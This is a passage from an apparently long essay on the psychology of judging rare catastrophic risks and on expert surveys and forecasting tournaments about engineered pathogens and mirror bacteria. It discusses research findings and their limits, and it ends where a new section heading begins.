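Events that have actually happened are even easier to picture. In *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, estimated how many people die each year from 41 causes. They knew roughly which causes were common and which were rare, but they overestimated most of the rare ones, such as botulism and tornadoes, and underestimated the common ones. They thought homicide killed about as many Americans as stroke, but stroke killed about 11 times as many. Newspaper coverage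 was skewed in similar ways, though later work has found only limited evidence that the news explains people's errors.

The same paper cites a 1962 study of people living on flood plains, who seemed to treat the worst flood they had experienced as the worst they needed to worry about. We should expect people to make this mistake with heavy-tailed hazards. When a hazard is unprecedented, they have no experience on which to base even that limit.

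### Causes missing from a list

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. In *Fault Trees* (2012, first published in 1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice missing branches. College students saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with six named branches and one for "all other problems", and estimated how many failures out of 100 belonged to each branch. Other students saw a tree with only three named branches.

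Students with the full tree assigned 7.8% of failures to "other". In one of the shortened trees, "other" also covered the removed branches, so its share should have risen to 46.8%. It only doubled, and the students moved most of the missing probability to the causes still listed. A second study repeated the result and also found that people with shortened trees thought the car was less likely to fail to start.

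Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, however, found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully. The basic effect has therefore been replicated, and knowledge reduces it, though how much varies between studies.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, considered three explanations for why people underestimate the "other" category in a list of causes. People may fail to think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which causes belong under "other", or they may trust whoever drew up the list to have included everything important. All three could apply to a government's register of threats. Officials who see influenza, smallpox and laboratory leaks on a list, followed by "other biological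 risks", will probably give that last category too little weight, even if they would agree when asked that the list is incomplete. They could end up treating unlisted risks as negligible without ever deciding to.

### Taking an event apart

The opposite happens when somebody breaks a vague category into specific possibilities. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a theory around this in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. If H is one hypothesis and A is the alternative, and s stands for how much support each description brings to mind, then the judged probability of H is

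$$P(H, A) = \frac{s(H)}{s(H) + s(A)}.$$

Suppose a reader finds one unit of support for "this organism would spread" and nine for "it would fail", so they judge the probability of spread to be 10%. That figure can change without the reader learning anything new about the organism. If an advocate splits the first description into three routes, and the reader finds 0.6 units of support for each, the support for spreading rises to 1.8 and the judged probability to 1.8/10.8, or about 17%. If a sceptic instead splits the ways to fail, and this doubles their support to 18, the judged probability falls to about 5%.

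Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the effect in doctors. They gave 59 junior doctors at Stanford a short description of a patient with abdominal pain. Half estimated the probabilities of two named diagnoses and "none of the above", which received 50% on average. The other half saw a list with three more diagnoses, and gave those three and "none of the above" a combined average of 69%. Lengthening the list lowered the average probability of gastroenteritis, one of the two original diagnoses, from 31% to 16%.

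In another test, 52 experienced physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man who had had a heart attack. Each estimated one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying within a year of leaving, living one to ten years, or living longer. The four averages added up to 164%, when they should have added up to 100%. Each group had also overestimated its outcome compared with published frequencies, so at least here we know that spelling out one possibility produced a real exaggeration. (In the fault-tree experiment we know only that the answers were inconsistent, since nobody compared them with records of actual breakdowns.)

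The exaggeration disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Of 149 medical students, half estimated the chance that the patient would survive his stay in hospital and half the chance that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. People therefore exaggerate a possibility when a description spells it out and leaves the alternatives vague, not simply because they are asked about it.

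Unpacking can leave an estimate unchanged or even lower it. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that typical examples made no difference and that atypical ones could lower the estimate. People judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease", apparently because the examples drew attention away from more likely causes such as cancer. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai report four experiments with 1,115 people in which varied examples produced higher estimates than similar ones. For example, people thought an Italian businessman was more likely to visit "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city" than "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European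 city".

Tversky and Koehler's original account is therefore too simple, but there is solid evidence that the way an event is described changes how likely people think it is. Mirror bacteria are a very atypical example of a disease, so mentioning them could raise a person's estimate of the risk from mirror bacteria but lower their estimate of the risk of epidemics in general.

### Multiplying several steps

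Readers of a warning with five premises must judge how likely all five are to be true together, and people are bad at this kind of judgment even when the individual chances are in front of them. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, showed people sets of three spinners, each partly black, and asked for the chance that all three arrows would land on black. The true chances were about 12.5%, 1.6% and 0.2%. The joint chance cannot be larger than the chance for the least likely spinner, but fewer than half the participants consistently kept their answers within that limit. As a group, participants greatly overestimated the joint probability, and even those who stayed within the limit tended to overestimate the smallest ones.

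Spinners are an easy test, because they involve no story to sway people and nothing to misremember. A coherent scenario should make people's judgments worse. Fischhoff also mentions that people may have trouble using very small numbers, and may assign too high a minimum probability to anything they consider possible. If someone never goes below 1%, then for 20 independent routes to disaster, the chance that at least one leads to disaster comes out to at least 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, however implausible the routes are.

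### Overweighting and discarding

The best-known experiments on small probabilities use gambles. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered 72 people a choice between a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 5,000 and a certain gain of 5. Both options have the same expected gain, but 72% took the gamble. When the same amounts were losses, 83% preferred to lose 5 for certain. In both cases people acted as if the probability were higher than 1 in 1,000. This is consistent with many people buying both lottery tickets and insurance.

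Kahneman and Tversky also described a stage in which people simplify a choice before weighing it, and may discard extremely unlikely outcomes. They wrote that "highly unlikely events are either ignored or overweighted", and their theory does not predict which will happen. In 2020 researchers put 17 of the original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. Overweighting appeared in every country, although most of the effects were smaller than in 1979.

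In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted a curve to the weight w that people give to a probability p:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

For losses, they estimated γ at 0.69. At that value, people treat a 1% chance as if it were about 4%, a 1 in 1,000 chance as if it were about eight times as likely as it is, and a one in a million chance as if it were about 72 times as likely. The last two figures are unreliable because the curve was fitted to the choices of 25 graduate students, with probabilities no lower than 1%. A smooth curve also can't describe people who ignore an unlikely outcome entirely.

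In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (1993), Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey had volunteers bid in laboratory auctions for insurance against losing money. When the loss was unlikely, the bids split into two groups, with some people bidding nothing and others bidding far more than the expected loss. The average bid hides this split. If half the bidders offer nothing and half offer four times the expected loss, the mean is twice the expected loss, which suggests that people are mildly cautious even though none of the bidders are.

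Not every study finds a cluster of responses at zero. Susan Laury, Melayne McInnes and Todd Swarthout reported in *Insurance Decisions for Low-Probability Losses* (2009) that participants bought more insurance against rare, large losses than against more common, smaller ones with the same expected loss. They suggest that low probability may not be why people go without disaster insurance in ordinary life. That seems only partly plausible to me, because in a laboratory the experimenter presents the risk to participants, so they can't simply fail to think about it.

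People who learn about a risk from experience make a different mistake, which is to give rare outcomes too little weight. Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students choices such as losing 3 points for certain or taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Half read the odds. The others pressed buttons to sample the outcomes for as long as they liked before choosing. Of those who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who sampled.

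Small samples explain part of the gap between how people judge described and experienced risks. Students typically sampled each option only about seven times, and the chance of never seeing a 10% event in seven tries is 0.9⁷, or 48%. For a 1-in-1,000 event, it is over 99%. A large review in 2018 confirmed the gap, though its size depends on the kind of choice. A biologist who has worked for 30 years without a serious accident has also seen only a small sample, as has a government that has never faced an engineered organism. Someone who first reads about the hazard in a newspaper has only the description.

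### When one in a million feels like one in a thousand

People have trouble telling one tiny probability from another, even when they accept the figures. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman asked people how safe they would feel near a chemical plant with a stated yearly chance of a fatal accident of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. People who saw only one figure gave about the same safety rating whichever figure they saw, although the highest chance was 100 times the lowest.

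Strong feelings may make people even less sensitive to differences in probability. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) found that students would pay a median of $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, they would pay $1 and $18. In another experiment, 40 students chose between $50 and a kiss from a favourite film star. Most preferred the money when both were certain, but most preferred the kiss when each had only a 1% chance. The Many Labs 2 project repeated the kiss experiment with thousands of people in 2018 and did not find this reversal. The shock result is more relevant to disasters, but the failed replication means it deserves less confidence than textbooks tend to give it.

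The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term probability neglect for cases where people react to how bad an outcome is and largely ignore how likely it is. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. A tenfold increase in the risk raised the average offer less than threefold with a plain description of the cancer, and less than twofold with a gruesome one. The sample was small, so the direction of the result matters more than the exact ratios.

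People also tend to give little weight to the number of victims. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop birds from drowning in oil ponds. For 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds, the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found something similar with human lives in 1997. Students saw more benefit in saving 4,500 refugees from a camp of 11,000 than in saving 4,500 from a camp of 250,000.

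The errors people make by being insensitive to probability can multiply those they make by being insensitive to harm. Someone who barely responds to a hundredfold difference in either could treat two hazards alike even though one has 10,000 times the expected loss of the other.

### How one person can make both errors

Before hearing about mirror bacteria, a person has no memory or mental image of a disaster caused by them. The hazard falls under "all other causes", a category that the fault-tree experiments suggest people will underweight. If the person considers the hazard, the long history without such a disaster and the habit of simplifying both make them more likely to dismiss it. In practice, the person treats the probability as zero, even if they would never call the event impossible.

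A documentary or a well-written article may then describe the hazard in detail. This makes it seem more likely, because each part of the description adds support while the reasons it might not happen stay vague. The vivid images also arouse feelings that depend mostly on the outcome. A stated probability could bring the estimate back down, but one in 10,000 and one in 10 million feel much the same. So people may go from ignoring the hazard to dreading it without ever holding an estimate that the evidence supports, and may ignore it again when the story fades. Earthquake insurance sales follow a similar pattern, according to Slovic and colleagues, jumping after an earthquake and declining as memories fade.

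This account combines experiments that mostly compared different people, and few of them followed the same person from neglecting a risk to being alarmed by it and back. Because the doctors were randomly assigned, those who saw the short list would probably have answered like the others if they had seen the long one, so it is reasonable to apply their result to individuals. The split in the insurance bids is weaker evidence, because it could just as well come from two kinds of people with stable habits.

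A rise after a vivid description is also not always a mistake. Someone who had put the risk at zero was wrong to begin with, and the description may have corrected an oversight. The experiments can show that an estimate depends on the wording, but only independent evidence about the hazard can show which wording brings people closer to the truth. (Whether it can ever be rational to ignore a tiny risk is a separate question, and one for decision theory.)

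Attempts to reassure people can alarm them for the same reason. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who defends a nuclear waste site by listing all the improbable ways it might leak. The audience may leave thinking that more could go wrong than they had realised.

### Presentations that help

Presenting a neglected risk over a longer period can make people notice it. In a pilot study by Slovic and colleagues, people who considered the risks of a lifetime of driving, including a 33% chance of a disabling injury, were more favourable to seat belts than people who considered a single trip. The researchers did not know whether these people would actually wear seat belts. The method is hard to apply to mirror bacteria because nobody knows when the risk would begin.

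Comparisons help if they are detailed enough. Kunreuther and colleagues found that people could distinguish the chemical plants when given fairly rich descriptions of other risks at different points on the same scale, but not when given only a comparison with car accidents. But the choice of comparison can also make a risk seem larger or smaller, as Windschitl, Martin and Flugstad showed with invented diseases in *Context and the Interpretation of Likelihood Information*. Participants felt that women were less vulnerable to a disease when it was common among men than when it was rare among men, even though the rate among women was the same.

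Another problem with catalogues of everyday risks is that they usually reduce each hazard to one number, such as days of life lost. This hides how uncertain the number is and whether the deaths happen one at a time or all at once, which are the two facts a reader most needs about an extreme biological hazard.

Expressing risks as frequencies, such as "3 in 1,000" in place of "0.3%", has had mixed results. Tversky and Koehler found that people's estimates for the parts of an event add up to more than their estimate for the whole, but that the excess is smaller when they judge frequencies than when they judge probabilities. Answers still depend heavily on the wording, however. When Fischhoff and Donald MacGregor asked people how many of every 100,000 influenza patients die, the average answer was 393. When they instead told people that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and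 asked how many die, the average was 4,800, or only 6 per 100,000. Frequencies can also mislead if the denominators differ. In a 1997 study by Kimihiko Yamagishi, people rated a disease that kills 1,286 out of 10,000 as riskier than one that kills 24.14 out of 100.

Redelmeier and colleagues give the most useful advice for a hazard with no known frequency, which is to unpack broad categories and compare possibilities at the same level of detail. For mirror bacteria, this would mean listing the ways an organism might fail to spread as carefully as the ways it might succeed, and asking for estimates of both. This keeps whichever side wrote the description from gaining an advantage, though it won't produce a correct probability.

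### From students to experts

Most of these experiments involved students, modest sums and odds that the experimenter knew. An expert judging a global hazard knows far more and has far more at stake, but has no known odds to work from. The effects are therefore unlikely to be the same size in expert judgments. For example, we can't use a weighting curve fitted to 1% gambles to estimate how much an immunologist exaggerates a risk of unknown size.

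The effects of how a risk is described carry over better, because researchers have found them in professionals working on familiar problems. Mechanics did not notice that branches were missing from a diagram of a car, and physicians gave incompatible forecasts for a heart attack. Thirty-two men with experience of planning searches for lost people gave a higher probability that the missing person was outside the search area when they first went through five ways the person could have left it.

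Evidence from trainees suggests that wording can change what professionals would do as well as what they believe. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 medical students about a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache. Of those who saw only sinusitis mentioned as a possible cause, 20% would have ordered a brain scan, compared with 32% of those who saw sinusitis along with four more serious possibilities.

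Experts, too, tend to be overconfident. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it. If the engineers had judged their own uncertainty well and independently, the chance of this happening would have been 0.5⁷, or less than 1%.

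Experts on mirror bacteria have some protections that students in laboratory experiments lack. They can take months over a judgement, consult people in other fields and argue with colleagues who disagree, as the scientists behind the 2024 warning did. Such arguments can reveal overlooked possibilities. They are less good at correcting the size of an estimate, because nobody has ever had the kind of feedback about a mirror organism that mechanics and doctors get when they eventually find out what was wrong with the car or the patient.

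## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Forecasters can learn from their mistakes, as mechanics and doctors do, if somebody keeps score. A common measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability a person gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who really believes the chance is q expects a score of

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2,$$

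which is smallest when p equals q, so it doesn't pay to exaggerate.

For very rare disasters, scores like this barely separate good forecasts from bad ones. Suppose one person puts the chance of a catastrophe this century at 1%, another puts it at 0.01%, and none occurs. Their scores differ by only 0.0001. A safe century was 99% likely on the first estimate and 99.99% likely on the second, so it favours the lower estimate by odds of about 1.01 to 1. If a catastrophe kills everyone, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Researchers who want probabilities for such events therefore put most of their effort into how they ask for them.

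### Ways of asking

Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources that quantify threats to civilisation. They found that 45% relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. They also rated the available methods on how well each uses evidence and handles uncertainty, how easily a small research group could apply it, and how useful its results are for policy.

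| Method | Use of evidence | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract arguments, such as reasoning from humanity's place in history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks, which link causes by conditional probabilities | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
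| Adapting an existing large model | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Averaging a survey | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Averaging with more weight on some people | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

These ratings are informal, and no method does well on everything. The two that handle uncertainty best need either a good existing model or a probability for every link between causes. Nobody has either for mirror bacteria, which leaves the methods that rely on opinion.

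Surveys can improve on a plain average of experts' estimates by asking the experts test questions with known answers and giving more weight to those who do well. This works for ordinary questions, but no test question resembles an unprecedented catastrophe. Tournaments similarly identify superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts. But Beard and colleagues note that superforecasters' accuracy fell significantly when they had to look more than a year ahead.

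Structured elicitation is designed to improve the judgements themselves. In the Delphi technique, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer a set of questions and a facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons. People with extreme answers have to justify them, and then everyone answers again. A newer version, the IDEA protocol, lets experts argue openly but collects their final numbers in private, so that nobody has to back down in front of colleagues. Beard and colleagues want researchers to use both methods far more, though they warn that panels can drift into false consensus or divide into opposing groups.

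Careful questioning can also change the minds of experts who reflexively call an event impossible. When the researcher David Manheim asked infectious-disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they tended to say it could never happen. Manheim asked for a fundamental reason why not, and then asked what such a disease would have to be like. After that, only one expert still called it impossible, now arguing that public health measures would always stop it. The experts still refused to let Manheim quote them, because they thought that even discussing such events could harm their reputations. A survey that stops at the first answer may therefore record a probability rounded to zero instead of a considered estimate. But Manheim's questions all encouraged the experts to see the disease as possible, and describing a possibility in detail tends to make it seem likelier whether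 or not it is.

Even after everyone has answered, the result depends on how somebody combines the numbers. The ordinary average of 1% and 0.01% is about 0.5%, while the geometric mean is 0.1%. Medians can also contradict each other. Suppose three experts estimate the chance that someone builds a dangerous organism and the chance of catastrophe if they do:

| | Someone builds it | Catastrophe if built | Both |
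|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Expert B | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Expert C | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 9% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 25%, almost three times the median of the experts' own answers.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters made forecasts about threats to humanity. Participants first worked alone and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams, read one another's forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Each team wrote up the best case for its median forecast and for higher and lower ones.

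Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the organisers also asked participants to predict each other's answers. They can score those predictions at once, and they paid bonuses to people who predicted well and also wrote persuasive arguments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the people who best predicted others' answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. That supports the lower estimates only if people who are good at predicting their colleagues' answers are also good at predicting real events. The institute is still testing whether they are, and a person could predict the others' answers well just by knowing which mistakes they tend to make.

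The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population to below 5,000. By 2100, the median expert expected a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction from all causes. The median superforecaster expected 9% and 1%. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, gives the medians for disease:

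| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Biological risk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, natural pathogen | 1% | 0.85% |
| Catastrophe, engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction, natural pathogen | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Extinction, engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |

Experts and superforecasters nearly agree about natural catastrophes, but their estimates of extinction from engineered pathogens differ a hundredfold. Most of that gap comes from how likely they think a catastrophe is to end in extinction. Dividing each group's median probability of extinction by its median probability of catastrophe suggests that experts thought about one engineered catastrophe in three would end in extinction, while superforecasters thought about one in 80 would. These ratios are only a rough guide, because they need not match what any individual believes.

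The organisers kept these four questions out of the main tournament because they feared that participants would create information hazards by writing and discussing their reasons. Instead, they asked the questions in private surveys before and after the tournament, and participants gave no explanations. This was prudent, but readers have no arguments to check behind the estimates for the worst biological outcomes.

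The expert figures also come from very few people. Only 14 of the 80 experts specialised in biological risk, eight of them graduate students, and just seven answered the final survey. The tournament recruited partly through organisations that work on threats to humanity, whose staff are presumably more worried than most biologists. It ended two years before the warning about mirror bacteria appeared in *Science*, so forecasters couldn't take that warning into account when they estimated the risk from engineered pathogens.

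For a milder outcome, a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years, participants did write down their reasons. Most teams started from the historical rate, usually citing 0.3% to 0.35% per year, which implies a chance of about 20–24% by 2100. Their final medians for natural pathogens were lower, at 3.63% for superforecasters and 8.14% for biological risk experts. If the annual risk is constant, these medians imply that it has fallen to about a seventh of the historical rate for superforecasters and about a third for experts. Participants mostly credited modern medicine and faster vaccines. Those are sensible reasons to go below the historical rate, but the teams often didn't say how they had weighed them against denser travel and ageing populations.

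The experts' answers about specific dangers fit poorly with their overall pessimism. Their median forecast for the number of biological weapons attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, and they expected slightly fewer deadly laboratory escapes than superforecasters did. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates to specific dangers, or that the experts were thinking of dangers the questions didn't cover.

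### Why so few people changed their minds

Four months of discussion and cash incentives did little to bring the superforecasters and experts closer to agreement. Their estimates of the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens moved further apart, as the superforecasters' median fell about tenfold while the experts' rose slightly. Dropouts may explain some of this change, since half of the biological risk experts skipped the final survey.

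Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were patiently weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, which is easier when forecasts can't be proved wrong for decades. Consistent with the second explanation, participants who were most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. They also overestimated how worried others were.

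Participants gave more mundane explanations for the failure to agree. In comments on the institute's announcement, some recalled waiting more than a week for replies, struggling with hastily written notes and barely knowing their mostly anonymous teammates. One had spent about 90 minutes on a first forecast for a single pandemic question. The failure is therefore partly evidence about how well comment threads work, and a few long conversations might have produced more agreement.

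### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, the researchers showed people from the same sample example probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then asked for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than the earlier estimate.

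The new question both changed the format and added examples, so the survey can't show which change mattered more. Either way, the public's 5% can't be a settled belief. People who answer in percentages may feel that 1% is the lowest serious answer, much as Fischhoff suspected of people judging unlikely events.

The implications for the tournament are less clear. An institute employee expected a smaller effect there, because most experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A reader replied that an effect 1,000 times smaller than the public's would still change the results enormously. Until someone repeats the comparison with experts, a figure such as 1% for extinction from engineered pathogens may partly reflect the units in which the question was asked.

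### Risks that nobody listed

A survey can cover only the hazards its designers think of. In 2024 seven forecasters who work together as Samotsvety estimated the chance that various calamities would kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. They put natural pandemics at 22% and biological weapons at 2.2%. They gave 21% to "the unexpected", meaning anything not on their list, even though they had tried to list everything plausible.

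The students and mechanics in the fault-tree experiments gave too little weight to "all other problems". These forecasters avoided that mistake or made a smaller one, but 21% for an undefined category doesn't help anyone decide what to prepare for. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy for AI risks that would also suit biology. One team would imagine detailed disasters and a separate team of insurance underwriters would price the risk of each, with each round informing the next. Separating the teams stops people from putting odds on their own stories, but a vivid story could still sway the underwriters, so they would also need equally detailed accounts of how each disaster might fail to happen.

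### How the first forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. None concerned a catastrophe, but they gave the organisers a first chance to check who had forecast well. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than members of the public. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules: assuming that nothing would change, and assuming that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

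The simple rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Someone who assumed that nothing would ever go wrong would have looked skilful on those questions, and would also look skilful on questions about mirror bacteria until somebody released them.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This happened in July 2025. But they overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not too cautious about technology in general.

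The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. So far it hasn't, because the most and least accurate participants were equally worried about the long-term risks.

### Forecasts of an epidemic caused by people

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a narrower survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

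A person who gives both figures must think it fairly unlikely that AI will pass the test in time. If t is the chance that it does, and x is the risk if it does not, then

$$0.3\% = t \times 1.5\% + (1-t)\,x.$$

Since x can't be negative, t is at most 20%. Most participants expected AI to reach this level only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested an OpenAI model that had already reached it by April 2025.

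When the institute surveyed another group later in 2025, the median forecast for a similar epidemic was again 0.3%, rather than 1.5%. The groups and the definitions differed slightly, so the comparison is imperfect. But it suggests that the experts had imagined a more capable kind of AI than one that merely passes the test, or that forecasters revise their estimates less than they say they will.

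The experts were more optimistic about safeguards. They put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI had given half of non-experts a dangerous laboratory skill. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their models proprietary and resistant to misuse, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. This is only a forecast of what the measures would achieve, but because the same people made both estimates, the difference between them is probably more reliable than either number.

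### A trial that could score the forecasters

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, directly tested whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models from mid-2025. The core set of procedures was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without.

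Only four people with AI and five without it succeeded, so the result is imprecise. AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the procedures, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical procedure about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before failing. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect of those models on beginners, but it can't rule out a modest one. It also provides little evidence about experienced biologists or the stronger models released since.

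The institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast for the group with AI was 27%, about five times the true figure. Superforecasters came closest with 16%. Virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off with 40%. The groups of forecasters were small and the differences between them could be due to chance, but the result is a reason not to assume that knowing a subject makes someone good at forecasting it.

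Three months later, 65 of the 77 learned the result and estimated the risk of an epidemic again. Their median estimate fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of them didn't change their answer. This may be reasonable, because a beginner's success in a laboratory is only one of many things that affect the chance of an epidemic. Together with the tournament, the result also shows that forecasters can underestimate how well AI will score on a test while overestimating how much it will help someone with laboratory work.

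### When mirror life might become possible

Published estimates of when mirror life could be created are dates or ranges without probabilities. *Mirror life at the crossroads* (Fujiwara, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) reports on two Japanese symposia where speakers disagreed widely. James Smith of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund said mirror life could be possible within 10 to 30 years. Fujiwara and colleagues write that many scientists in the field expect it in a few decades, but a leading researcher in the audience thought even 100 years might not be enough. Zhu, who makes mirror molecules, thinks creating a mirror organism is well beyond present-day science.

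Some of these views are compatible. Something can be far beyond present-day science and still be possible in 30 years, and "could be possible within 30 years" is a much weaker claim than "will probably exist by then". But the researcher who doubted that a century would be enough disagrees with the others. Measuring that disagreement would require asking them all the same question, such as by what year they think there is a 10% chance that the capability will exist, and by what year a 50% chance.

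Recent progress in AI has not visibly changed the published dates. The range in Glickstein's 2026 guide is the same as Smith's, and WHO's estimate of at least a decade is consistent with both. AI may make little difference, or the estimates may be out of date. The tournament's record on AI is a reason to suspect the latter, but the trial is a reason not to assume that AI would speed up laboratory work as much as it speeds up thinking. None of these estimates separates the work that AI could speed up from the work that depends on slow chemistry.

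Policy is easier to forecast because the answers will arrive soon. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asks whether major non-governmental research funders will restrict mirror biology research or require oversight of it by the end of 2030. It also asks whether American, European or British agencies will apply their rules for research that could be misused to mirror biology. The results will help planners judge whether anyone is likely to be allowed to do this research, though they can't show how a mirror organism would behave.

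### What agreement and disagreement prove

Averaging many opinions works when people make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel out. If n people's errors are equally large and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, the 73 superforecasters who answered the tournament's final survey would be worth about two independent ones. Even with a correlation of 0.1, they would be worth about nine. Nobody knows the true correlation for catastrophes, but it is unlikely to be near zero, since everyone has read much the same papers and nobody has seen the event. Participants who gave high estimates for one threat also tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that a general outlook was influencing their answers as well as the evidence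 on each threat.

It also matters whether people agreed before or after they saw one another's forecasts. In the follow-up to the trial, forecasts of the epidemic risk moved much closer together. But participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result, so some may simply have moved towards the group's view.

Agreement also depends on which experts are counted. The warning in *Science* came from people who had worked on it together. At the Tokyo symposium, which drew researchers who build synthetic cells, most attendees saw no problem with creating mirror cells that were fragile and controllable. A physicist there guessed that a single escaped mirror organism would almost certainly die out. Both groups were expert, but neither was a random sample of biologists, so the number of people in either group who held a view is weak evidence.

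The reasons experts give are more useful than a count of how many hold each view. At the other Japanese meeting, the evolutionary biologist Chikara Furusawa argued that the global threat may be relatively low, partly because mirror bacteria could not pick up useful genes from natural life and so would adapt slowly. Biologists can examine his argument without knowing how many people share it, and it challenges Cooper and Sweere's expectation that mirror bacteria would start adapting before their predators did.

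Williams lists published estimates of the chance that biological risks destroy or permanently cripple humanity within about a century, and they range from 0.01% to 3.3%. The definitions vary, but not enough to explain a gap of more than 300-fold. At least some of these estimates must be badly wrong, and nobody can tell which by checking track records. A decision-maker who uses only the middle figure ignores the surveys' most reliable finding, which is how far apart informed people remain after seeing the same evidence.

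## How scientists have acted on such warnings since 1975

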